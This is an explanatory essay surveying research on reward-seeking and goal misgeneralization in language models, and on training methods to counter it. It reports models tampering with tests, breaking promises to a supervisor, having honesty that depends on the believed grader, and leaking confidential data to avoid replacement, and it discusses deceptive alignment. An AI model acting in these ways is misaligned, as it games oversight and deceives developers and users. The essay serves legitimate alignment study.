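*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives examples of this from a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. One model chose the users' preferred style because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice. Another called the stated grader preference a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. The researchers picked these transcripts by hand, so the examples show that such reasoning occurs but not how often.

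Tests of this kind sometimes do reveal the proxy. In another selected transcript, a user asked for an odd number, but the prompt also included a seemingly stray block of data describing a grader that rewards even numbers. The model answered 4. If it had given an odd number, we couldn't have told whether it was following the user or had realized it was being tested.

### What counts as reward-seeking

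Højmark and colleagues define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader could be a reward model in training, the scorer of a test or a monitor that watches the model in use. A model can earn high reward without being a reward-seeker. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle and hit targets for points instead of finishing the race, but it had no concept of a grader. Reward-seeking can also vary by context, since a model might reason about graders in programming tasks that resemble its training but rely on other habits in ordinary conversation.

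The reasoning that models write before they answer is an imperfect measure of reward-seeking. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two saved copies of an OpenAI model mentioned the grader in their reasoning in 30–32% of transcripts but took an action aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so at least some of those actions came without any such reasoning. A model can also reason about its grader and then ignore what the grader rewards.

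The researchers instead ask whether the model would have acted differently if it had believed the grader rewarded something else. To find out, they have to change what the model believes about the grader without the model treating the change as part of a test.

### Two copies of a model with opposite beliefs

They do this by *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which means training a model on invented documents written as though some claim were true. The model learns the claim the way it learns facts in pretraining, so the prompt doesn't need to mention it.

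The main experiments use three choices of programming style that have little effect on code quality. The first is whether to build a list with a *list comprehension*, a compact one-line form in Python, or with an explicit loop. The second is whether to use single or double quotation marks, and the third is whether a program handles errors gracefully or stops at once.

For one comparison, the researchers describe a fictional world in which OpenAI's automatic code grader rewards comprehensions. A language model expands the description into about 4,600 documents, such as style guides, news articles and academic papers. A second set of the same size describes another authority that prefers loops. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on both sets together, about 20 million tokens in all. They fine-tune a second copy on documents in which the grader rewards loops and the other authority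 prefers comprehensions. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses comprehensions.

The documents describe what each authority prefers but never show an AI system acting on those preferences. If they did, a copy could imitate that system regardless of what it believed about the grader.

The other authority is either the people who use AI coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership (representing the developer), or an invented European Union law. The law is a control because it should have the least influence on how a model writes code.

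### Why one belief is not enough

A simpler test would implant only the belief that the grader rewards comprehensions, but a model could then use more of them without seeking reward. A model that aims to serve the user might infer that users like comprehensions too, which Højmark and colleagues call *belief transfer*. In a shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they add that the documents might simply bring comprehensions to mind.

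Their first attempts failed because of belief transfer. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, and then fine-tuned it on documents about a European law requiring comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want it to comply with the law, so it used comprehensions. The models changed their behaviour by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the researchers couldn't use the change to tell whom each model was trying to please.

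Giving the grader and another authority conflicting preferences prevents that inference. If the documents also say that users want loops, a model that writes comprehensions can't be doing so to serve users. It might still suppose that OpenAI's leadership agrees with the grader, which is a reason to repeat the comparison with documents that say the leadership wants loops.

Let $f$ be a feature such as using comprehensions, and $\neg f$ its opposite. Write $R(G_f, A_{\neg f})$ for how often $f$ appears in the work of the copy that has learned that the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other authority $A$ prefers $\neg f$. The grader gap is

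$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, A_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, A_f)$$

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of its programs and the second in 60%, the gap is 30 percentage points toward the grader's preference. A model that uses comprehensions in 90% of its programs regardless of what it has read has a gap of zero.

Percentages make it hard to compare features, because one that already appears 98% of the time has little room to rise. For most results the researchers therefore use the difference in log-odds:

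$$\Delta_f = \operatorname{logit} R(G_f, A_{\neg f}) - \operatorname{logit} R(G_{\neg f}, A_f), \qquad \operatorname{logit} R = \ln\frac{R}{1-R}$$

On this scale, going from 98% to 99% counts for more (0.70) than going from 50% to 60% (0.41).

A simplified model helps to interpret the gap. Suppose that a model's ordinary log-odds of using $f$ are $b$, that the grader's preference shifts them by $g$ in the preferred direction, and that the other authority's preference shifts them by $a$. Then the two copies have log-odds of $b + g - a$ and $b - g + a$, and

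$$\Delta_f = 2(g - a)$$

The model's baseline style preference, $b$, cancels out of the gap, and so would any effect that the documents have on both copies equally. But the gap measures only the difference between the two authorities' influence, so it is zero if neither authority influences the model and also if both influence it equally.

### Checkpoints of o3

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four *checkpoints*, copies saved at different points during a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Each checkpoint required 36 fine-tuned copies, one for each combination of three features, six pairs of authorities and two directions.

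The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early to the late checkpoints against all three opponents. The gaps between pairs of other authorities, such as users and the leadership, changed comparatively little. The growth was clearest on short Python problems and on a task involving a promise. The evidence was mixed on two other sets, one of ethical dilemmas and one of longer programming exercises, and the researchers don't know why.

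They put the probability that the average gap had increased at 1.000 for every pairing with the grader. This figure accounts for the limited number of answers they sampled, but it doesn't measure how often other training runs would show the same rise, and there was only one run. Most of the reported rates also come from a single fine-tuned copy. When the researchers repeated one fine-tuning five times on a smaller model, the final rates were between 82% and 86%. However, any two repeats shared more than 80% of their documents, so fully independent repeats might vary more.

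The flat gaps between other authorities suggest that the later checkpoints had not simply become more willing to obey anyone the documents described. They are weaker evidence against the explanation that later checkpoints remembered the documents better. In the simplified model, better memory would increase both $g$ and $a$, which would widen a gap that already favoured the grader but leave a near-zero gap close to zero. The researchers examined this explanation and several others separately, and concluded that none adequately accounts for the rise.

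Two studies using different methods also found that models respond more to reward, or exploit it more, after this kind of training. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that came to favour hints about reward over direct instructions during capabilities-focused reinforcement learning. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that using reinforcement learning to train models to reason substantially increased *specification gaming*, in which a model meets the literal terms of a task in a way its designers didn't intend. Neither result depends on implanting a belief in the model. But specification gaming could come from either a collection of narrow habits or an interest in the grader.

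### Honesty that depends on the grader

Quotation marks matter little, so the researchers also gave two copies of the model opposite beliefs about honesty. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

Both copies attempted a programming task that requires a restricted tool. To get the necessary access, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use the tool. It can then keep its promise and fail the task, or break the promise and finish. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise. The log-odds gaps are calculated from the reported percentages.

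| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke promises at about the same rate before it had read any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to do this. Reading documents in which the grader rewards finishing barely changed its behaviour, even though they also described a leadership that demanded honesty. After reading documents in which the grader rewards honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time, against the leadership's stated wishes.

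The first copy's results suggest that the second copy's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. Someone who tested only the second copy might have thought it was trustworthy.

Both sets of documents reduced the early checkpoint's promise-breaking well below its original rate. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made both copies more honest. The gap between the copies is still informative because an effect common to both cancels out.

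In a second test, a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies figures in a report to a regulator. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one. Both tests resemble situations in the documents, where an agent must choose between succeeding dishonestly and admitting failure, so they don't show how far the dependence on the grader extends.

### Checking the method on models with known dispositions

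Nobody knew beforehand what the o3 checkpoints were pursuing, so those results can't show whether the method works. To test it, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with publicly available parameters: one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each copy, they prompted the model to favour the chosen authority and kept the runs in which it did. They then rewrote the reasoning in those runs so that pleasing the authority appeared to be the model's own aim, and fine-tuned the copy on the edited runs.

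On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority for all three copies. The copy trained to please the grader had an 81-point gap between grader and user for comprehensions. But on the other three sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users had an average gap slightly in the grader's favour.

The researchers attribute this result to the copy rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and training it to please users was less effective than training it to please the grader. When asked directly, the copy trained to please users said it served them in 82% of its answers, while the copy trained to please the grader said it served the grader in 99%. The user-trained copy's gaps had also moved towards the user compared with the original model's. This explanation seems reasonable, but it implies that a small gap in the grader's favour doesn't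 reliably show whether a new model serves the grader or the user. A change in the gap between two versions of a model is better evidence, because unusually persuasive documents about the grader would affect both versions.

Another problem is that this method, unlike a test counterfactual, changes the network's parameters, and the changed network is then used to draw a conclusion about the original. In a separate test, the three copies took the action their authority wanted in 67–72% of cases before the extra fine-tuning and in 37–46% afterwards. They still favoured the right authority by about three to one, but the disposition was much weaker.

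A further check used two models that Redwood Research had trained to *reward-hack*, or get a high reward by cheating. Redwood had rewarded them for programs that passed automatic tests, and they learned to alter the tests. The grader gap for comprehensions, averaged over the three opposing authorities, was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version that cheats. For Kimi K2.5, another publicly available model, it rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood had separately got the impression that gpt-oss-120b absorbed its training more strongly than Kimi K2.5 did.

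Altering tests has nothing to do with list comprehensions, and the synthetic documents never mention the tricks these models had learned. If the models had learned only a habit of editing test files, we wouldn't expect a larger gap, so the increase suggests that they had learned something more general about satisfying a grader. This is a less strict check on the method than the one with the three trained copies, though, because nobody knew independently that the cheating models were reward-seekers. If the gap hadn't grown, one could have said that they had learned only a narrow trick.

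For the same reason, a count of how often a model cheats doesn't measure reward-seeking. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts exploiting faults in the test environment and using forbidden strategies as cheating, whatever the model's reason. It also believes the wording of the prompts can influence the rate.

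### What the grader gap leaves open

A model could have a large gap without thinking of reward as its goal. In an online discussion of *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, one participant suggests that models like o3 "want" to solve the task, but with a loose sense of solving it that can include tampering with the tests. That goal would be closer to the reward than to what people intended, without being the reward itself. If learning what a grader checks changes a model's idea of what solving the task means, the model could follow the grader's preferences in these experiments.

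The gap also applies only to the kind of task it was measured on, here mostly short programming problems. In another discussion, of *Models May Behave Differently in Graded Episodes*, one participant argued that an unconditional reward-seeker would be much less useful in everyday work than current models, because it would keep trying strategies that work only in training. Another replied that this argument relied too heavily on personal experience, which varies between users. If reward-seeking depends on the setting, models could behave as reward-seekers on graded programming tasks and still be useful elsewhere.

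A small gap is also hard to interpret because the fine-tuned models, which could usually say who preferred what when asked directly, didn't always recall it during a task, especially a complicated one. The researchers had to revise their documents and training procedure many times before they got reliable results. They acknowledge that if a new model showed no gap, they couldn't tell whether the procedure had failed or the model wasn't a reward-seeker.

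### Approval as an end or as a means

The method also doesn't show why a model pursues the grader's approval. The model might value approval for its own sake, or it might want approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its parameters. Højmark and colleagues call these *terminal* and *instrumental* reward-seeking. As long as the grader's judgment has consequences, both kinds of model act on what they believe the grader rewards, so reversing that belief would change their behaviour in the same way, and they could have the same gap.

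An instrumental reward-seeker would have no reason to satisfy graders once they could no longer influence what it cares about. A model that valued approval for itself might still seek it where it could, though it is unclear what it would do if there were no grader at all. Redwood Research adds that a model might instead want each action reinforced, or want developers to deploy it whether or not it gets a high reward, and that these motivations carry risks that differ in important ways.

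*Deceptive alignment* is the extreme case of instrumental reward-seeking. A deceptively aligned model, like the schemers in Carlsmith's counting argument, behaves well throughout training and testing because this serves an aim its developers didn't intend. It may act very differently once good behaviour no longer serves that aim.

Moving the coin distinguishes between the two candidate traits in the corridor example, but a new training case might not expose a deceptively aligned model. The model would try to work out what the developers wanted in that case too. Whenever it succeeded, it would earn the same reward as a model that shared their aims, so training would not favor either one.

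The o3 checkpoints were far from this ideal case. They often broke their promises in a test of honesty and wrote down their thoughts about the grader. The gap shows that their behaviour depended on what they believed about the grader, but it doesn't show that they had a further aim.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so obvious, because more serious problems would then probably come to light too. METR added that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since they could have learned to avoid detection. But a model that had really become better behaved would also show far fewer faults.

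Implanting beliefs can help with this only if models accept them. Højmark and colleagues searched the outputs in their study and found no clear sign that the models doubted what they had read, but the researchers aren't sure more capable models will be as easy to convince.

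## Changing training so that it favours the intended trait

When a proxy fits the training data as well as the intended trait does, developers can change the data or the reward so that the intended trait gets more reward, which creates selection for it. They can also leave the rewards equal and change something else, such as the text the model was trained on earlier, so that training is more likely to produce the intended trait. Their options depend mostly on what they know. Developers who can reward the right behaviour in new cases don't need to know what the proxy is. If they have no new cases, they need to know either the proxy or the reasons for the behaviour they want.

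### Searching for cases the agent gets wrong

The most direct remedy is to add cases in which the intended trait and the proxy earn different rewards, but designers can do this by hand only if they have thought of the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose having a program search for these cases. This requires a simulator that can produce the cases and a reward that is correct in them, but designers don't have to identify the proxy.

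The program, called an *adversary*, chooses the levels on which the agent trains, and it looks for levels where the agent's *regret* is high. Regret is the difference between what the best possible policy would earn in a level and what the agent earns there. If $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the average reward of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, the regret is

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

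The training objective, called *minimax regret*, is then to minimise the policy's highest regret in any level. The table compares three agents on this objective in three layouts of the corridor, one of which has a wall that no agent can get past.

| Agent | Coin in cell 10 | Coin in cell 2 | Coin behind the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the coin | reward 1, regret 0 | reward 1, regret 0 | reward 0, regret 0 |
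| Goes to the coin, but fails 3% of the time | reward 0.97, regret 0.03 | reward 0.97, regret 0.03 | reward 0, regret 0 |
| Goes right | reward 1, regret 0 | reward 0, regret 1 | reward 0, regret 0 |

Suppose there is no wall and the coin is in cell 10, except in one episode in 1,000, when it is in cell 2. The agent that goes right averages 0.999 and the clumsy coin-seeker averages 0.97, so training for the highest average reward selects the agent that goes right. Minimax regret selects the clumsy coin-seeker, because its regret never exceeds 0.03, while the other agent's regret is 1 when the coin is in cell 2. This holds however rare that layout is, as long as the adversary can find it.

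The adversary looks for high regret instead of low reward because one that looked for low reward could keep choosing the walled-off coin, where no agent can get any reward and there is nothing to learn. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training against an adversary that looks for low reward can leave the proxy in place.

They also prove that minimax regret rules out goal misgeneralization in principle. If an agent's highest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable, its average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on every mixture of the levels, including mixtures made up entirely of distinguishing ones. (This version of the result assumes that the agent can tell which level it is in.)

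The proof assumes an adversary that always finds the worst level, or comes close. The experiments with simulated mice used two adversaries that were more realistic. One samples levels from the ordinary training mixture, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps the levels with the highest regret for the agent to practise on. The other does the same and also randomly edits the levels it has kept, in case a variant is useful.

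In the mazes where the cheese was usually in the corner, training on a fixed mixture needed about 10% of mazes to have the cheese elsewhere, while all the regret-based methods worked with 1%. The strongest method edited levels and had access to the maximum possible reward for each one. It worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001%.

The researchers had to solve each maze with a separate algorithm to supply the adversary with the highest achievable reward, which developers couldn't do for most real tasks. Developers can instead estimate regret by subtracting the agent's current average reward in a level from the highest reward it has ever earned there. But suppose an agent in the corridor always goes right and has never touched a coin in cell 2. Its highest and average rewards in that layout are both 0, so its estimated regret is 0, although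 its true regret is 1. The adversary would then discard the layout the agent needs to practise on.

Something like this seems to have happened in the third task, in which a mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests. Most training mazes had three keys and ten chests, so it was nearly always worth picking up another key. The distinguishing mazes had ten keys and only three chests, so a mouse that had learned to value keys for themselves would waste time collecting more than it could use. Chests were so rare in those mazes that a mouse seldom scored well by chance, and the estimates of regret were misleading. With these estimates, the method that edited levels did worse than ordinary training on a fixed mixture.

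An adversary is also limited to the cases it can reach. In the main experiments, the edits never turned a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one, so the methods failed when the original mixture contained no distinguishing levels. The editing method worked even then once its edits could move the cheese away from the corner. The designers don't have to name the proxy, but their editing program has to be able to vary whatever separates the proxy from the intended trait. Changing only the colour of the corridor's walls, for example, wouldn't help.

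Of the methods considered here, this one most clearly selects for the intended trait, because it changes the training data until the proxy earns less reward. But it relies heavily on the reward being right in unusual cases. If the evaluator of the model that answers drivers' questions is wrong about a few roads, a truthful model loses reward on exactly those roads, so an adversary would measure high regret there and make the model practise on them. The search would then strengthen selection for telling the evaluator what she already believes.

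### Learning several candidates and choosing between them

Designers may have examples of new situations but not know the correct response to most of them. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) describes a two-stage method for this case. First, a program learns several different solutions that all fit the labelled training data. Then a few labels for examples from the new setting determine which solution to keep. A person needs to label only examples on which the solutions disagree, because other labels wouldn't help choose between them.

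In the corridor, the designers could train two networks that both walk to cell 10, and add a term to the loss that rewards them for giving different answers when the coin is in cell 2. If one network then goes right and the other left, a single label, "left", would be enough to choose between them.

The added term favours disagreement rather than coin-seeking, so the first stage doesn't select for the intended trait. That selection happens when the person chooses, but they can choose only among the candidates the program has found. Suppose one network has learned "go to the coin if it is in cell 10, and otherwise go left". It would pass the test with the coin in cell 2, but move away from a coin in cell 8. The designers would need at least one more label to catch this, and if neither network seeks the coin, adding labels won't produce one that does.

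*Diversify and Disambiguate* reports much better performance than earlier methods on highly underspecified data. It requires unlabelled examples from the new setting and a few labels, which the paper describes as modest requirements. The labels are easy to get only if people know the answers. Christiano and colleagues' two reporters disagree about the diamond only when someone has fooled the people watching, so asking those people to choose between the reporters would favour the human simulator.

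If developers can't find any distinguishing cases before deployment, the agent could ask for help after deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to work by Trinh and others (2024) on agents that detect an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert what to do, with a penalty for asking. Developers then don't have to foresee the new situation, but the agent still has to recognise it as unfamiliar. An agent that ignores the coin might not detect anything unusual about a corridor with the coin in cell 2.

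### Working against a known proxy

When developers know what the proxy is but have no cases that separate it from the intended trait, they can try to stop the model from learning the proxy. One method is *concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Casademunt and others introduced in 2025. During training, developers remove the part of the model's internal activations that carries an unwanted concept, so the model has to learn the task without it.

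Designers can make training favour the intended trait by removing the part of the network that produces the proxy behaviour. In the two-parameter corridor network, $b$ controls the tendency to go right wherever the coin is, and $w$ controls the response to the coin's direction. If the designers remove $b$ during training, an agent that had relied on it moves at random and usually fails to reach the coin, while an agent that relies on the coin's direction still reaches it nearly every time. The two agents no longer earn the same reward, even though the coin hasn't moved. But the designers have to know which part of the network to remove. This is easy with two parameters and much harder in a language model, where a concept may not correspond to any one identifiable part.

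In *inoculation prompting*, developers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, train the model on the same responses as before, and leave the instruction out when people use the model. This doesn't require access to the network's internals. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the method in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a model on school mathematics questions with answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters, and it kept both habits on unrelated questions. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the trained model almost never answered in Spanish without the instruction, but still often used capitals. An instruction to use capitals instead reduced the use of capitals but not of Spanish.

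The responses were the same in every version of the training, yet telling the model to do something stopped it from learning to do it. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, and so leaves less for training to change. A simple calculation shows how this could work. If a model gives a response with probability $p$, gradient descent on the loss $-\ln p$ pushes up the log-odds of that response with a strength of $1 - p$. Suppose a model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 95% of the time with it. The push towards Spanish is then 0.99 in ordinary training and 0.05 in inoculated training. The push towards capitals stays about the same, because the instruction doesn't mention them.

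The researchers tested this explanation by first teaching a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and a character called Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then inoculated the model against Spanish about as well as a direct instruction did. "You are Alice" was less effective against capitals, which the explanation doesn't predict. In their main experiment, inoculating one model against Spanish also made it learn to write in capitals less well, but this didn't happen with another model.

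Inoculation removes the selection against the intended trait but doesn't create selection for it. On the original data, a model that wrote capitalised English would have had a high loss, so training selected for Spanish. Once every prompt asks for Spanish, "always write in Spanish" and "write in Spanish when told to" fit the data equally well. The model usually ends up with the second disposition because it could follow instructions before training began.

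Inoculation also reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause it, and the trained models gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions. The models still learned the narrow habit in the data, such as writing insecure code. One dataset contained only odd but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. An instruction of similar length and wording that didn't mention the unwanted behaviour made little difference, so the effect depends on what the instruction means.

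In *Inoculation Prompting*, which appeared at about the same time, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried the method on cases closer to the corridor. They trained a model on conversations in which a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and asks whether it is right. The user is always right, so a model would confirm every answer whether it checked the arithmetic or simply agreed. Without inoculation, the model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. Most instructions that told the model to treat the user's solution as correct reduced this tendency, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the task.

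In another experiment, a model predicted restaurant reviewers' ratings from 0 to 4. The researchers arranged the training data so that reviews mentioning ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4 and other reviews a rating of 0 to 2, and they reversed this pattern in the test data. Telling the model during training that reviews about ambiance have higher ratings prevented most of the drop in test accuracy. An instruction about a different topic, such as food, did much worse.

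Wichers and colleagues also found a way to predict which instructions will work. Before training, they measured how strongly each instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour. In four out of five cases, this correlated with how well the instruction worked as an inoculation, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The fifth case was a model without instruction training, which did not follow the instructions. Some of them still worked as inoculations, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that many inoculation prompts failed to bring out harmful behaviour, possibly because models refuse harmful requests. Its researchers tried ten rewordings and found that asking for a "villainous and wicked advisor" worked better.

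The method has several costs:

- The developers have to know the unwanted behaviour well enough to describe it, so inoculation offers little protection against a proxy that nobody has thought of.
- Small changes in wording can matter a great deal. In the arithmetic experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".
- The protection may weaken with longer training, according to Wichers and colleagues' preliminary experiments.
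- Two of the six models that they tested became more willing to produce the unwanted behaviour when someone asked for it.

A more serious problem is that the behaviour can return without anyone asking for it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a variant in which the inoculation prompts contain an invented word that the model has learned. On questions like those in training, the model's misalignment score was 0.21 with an ordinary prompt and 0.51 with a prompt that mentioned quarantine. Prompts that mentioned a sandbox or a simulation also raised the score. Even a negated version of the training prompt often brought the behaviour back, although the size of the effect varied widely between seeds. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt brings the behaviour back more strongly when it puts the model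 into an internal state similar to its state during inoculated training. The prompt's wording predicted the effect less well. The evidence is a correlation from two behaviours in one family of models, so it doesn't establish that the similar state causes the behaviour.

This is what we would expect if several dispositions fit the inoculated data equally well, such as "write insecure code when told to" and "write insecure code when the prompt looks like a training prompt". *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to add examples that distinguish them. It uses the inoculation prompt only for examples that show the unwanted trait, and gives clean examples a mixture of other prompts, including ones that negate the inoculation prompt. The model then sees good behaviour paired with prompts that resemble the inoculation prompt. These pairings distinguish the two dispositions, but developers can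 create them only if they can tell which examples are clean.

### Changing what the model has read beforehand

The remaining approach changes the model before fine-tuning and leaves the fine-tuning data alone. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, start from the idea that examples of good behaviour don't determine the reasons for it. A *model spec* is a developer's written description of how a model should behave. In *midtraining*, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, the researchers train the model on a large and varied set of invented documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it. They then fine-tune the model on ordinary examples of the behaviour.

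In their simplest experiment, the fine-tuning data are conversations in which an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Someone could have these preferences because they like affordable things, because they like things associated with America, or just because of their taste in cheese. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. They midtrained two copies of a small Llama model, each on documents about one of the specs, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations.

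The copies generalised differently. The one that had read about affordability tended to prefer cheaper and more accessible options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies that had read the documents but not seen the cheese conversations showed the same tendencies less strongly, so the effect came partly from the documents alone and partly from combining them with the conversations. The results are averages over four seeds.

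Like the corridor with a fixed coin, the cheese conversations favour neither candidate. Both copies were fine-tuned on the same conversations, so selection in fine-tuning can't explain why the copies differ. The documents changed the model's starting point, and that affected which value it learned.

Li and colleagues then applied the method to *agentic misalignment*. In this test, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it, and can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data. Their spec explained, among other things, why a fear of being shut down can distort judgment. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations with no tools or emails to discover. The table shows how often the models took a harmful action.

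| Model | Before this training | Fine-tuning with written reasoning, no midtraining | Midtraining and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The middle column is a strong baseline whose fine-tuning examples include reasoning about the spec before each answer, an approach based on *deliberative alignment*. Midtraining alone was also much less effective than midtraining followed by fine-tuning. On both models, midtraining followed by fine-tuning on examples without reasoning did better than fine-tuning on examples with reasoning but no midtraining. This could help developers who read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble and don't want to train the model to write reasoning that merely looks good.

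The advantage may shrink with more fine-tuning data. Li and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the midtraining at 41 million tokens. With midtraining, Qwen2.5-32B needed about a fortieth as many examples to reach a similar result. But on Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning with written reasoning caught up with midtraining at the largest numbers of examples. Both methods brought harmful actions close to zero, so the test was too easy to show any remaining difference. These results also come from a single seed.

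The content of the spec also matters. The researchers compared a spec with five bare rules, a second that also explained the values behind the rules, and a third, as long as the second, that instead split the rules into more detailed ones. Both longer specs reduced harmful actions. Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify doing harm in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the more detailed rules and 2% with the explanations. This fits the idea that reasons help a model extend a rule to new cases, but more detailed rules also helped, so the experiment doesn't show that reasons are necessary.

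One concern is that a capable model might recognise the documents as a description of how its developers want it to appear, and pretend to fit it. The order of training may affect this risk. The Llama copies were trained on the documents before they had learned to act as an assistant, but the Qwen models had already had their chat training.

### How long the influence of the documents lasts

Two later experiments suggest that midtraining works best when nothing in the fine-tuning data conflicts with it. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter of rules for sharing work fairly, which never mentions cost. Another described clerks who maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew. The researchers then fine-tuned models on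 8,192 assignments in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice of crew.

When following the charter later meant passing over the cheapest crew, the model midtrained on the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model midtrained on profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This supports the result with the cheeses. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2%, with ones that went against the midtraining, these figures fell to 13% and 46%, even though the midtraining had used 190 million tokens.

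The 164 assignments are distinguishing cases, and they selected for the opposite motive. In the two-parameter corridor network, the starting parameters also mattered most when there were few or no distinguishing cases, and stopped mattering as the number of cases grew. Distinguishing cases that reward the intended trait can help developers in the same way. But a few bad labels could undo a lot of midtraining, and ordinary conversation might not reveal the change. The charter model with 2% conflicting assignments still described and endorsed the charter about as often as the model without them.

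The effect of midtraining also depended on the fine-tuning method. The researchers tried reinforcement learning instead of worked examples on another model, using the same kind of ambiguous assignments. When the model didn't write out its reasoning, midtraining on the charter raised the rate of charter-following by 34 percentage points after worked examples, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning. When the model did write out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew.

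Baines and colleagues also repeated the cheese experiment with six models. They looked for evidence that the documents changed what the models learned *from the cheese conversations*, and didn't just make them favour affordability or America directly. Let $T$ be how strongly a model shows the value, with the first sign showing whether it read the documents and the second whether it saw the conversations. The researchers calculated

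$$T(+,+) - T(-,+) - T(+,-) + T(-,-)$$

Suppose the documents alone raise a score from 0.30 to 0.40, the conversations alone raise it to 0.35, and both together raise it to 0.45. The result is $0.45 - 0.35 - 0.40 + 0.30 = 0$, because the two effects add up. If both together raised it to 0.60, the result would be 0.15, and the documents would have changed the effect of the conversations.

Across the six models and two values, the effect was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginally positive in one, and indistinguishable from zero in five. A model that showed the effect strongly for one value often didn't show it for the other. Each result came from one seed, and the researchers had to reconstruct some of the original data, so the inconsistency could be partly noise. Still, a developer who midtrains a single model can't be confident of getting the effect.

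Their replication of the agentic tests was more favourable. They closely reproduced the original improvement, with the released version of Qwen2.5-32B taking harmful actions 3% of the time. Then they replaced 2% of the fine-tuning examples with ones that broke the spec. Harmful actions rose from 6% to 31% in their own midtrained version, but to 65% without midtraining. When 20% of the examples broke the spec, the midtrained version did as badly as the model had originally. Unlike in the trading task, midtraining therefore offered some protection against conflicting examples, but it was limited.

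A spec might also cover behaviour that the fine-tuning never demonstrates. In the trading task, the researchers fine-tuned models on five of the charter's seven clauses and tested them on the other two. With midtraining, the largest model followed those two clauses 53% of the time instead of 19%, and a smaller model 37% instead of 26%. The gains were smaller when the midtraining documents described the two clauses but gave no examples of clerks applying them. This is discouraging for developers who hope to describe behaviour they cannot demonstrate.

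### A choice for the corridor

Suppose the corridor's designers can't move the coin during training, perhaps because the corridor is real and the coin is bolted to the floor of cell 10. They still want an agent that will go to a coin anywhere.

Minimax regret can't favour the intended trait here, because the only available layout has the coin in cell 10, and an agent that goes right has no regret there. A more careful reward can't favour it either, since an agent that seeks the coin makes the same moves as one that goes right.

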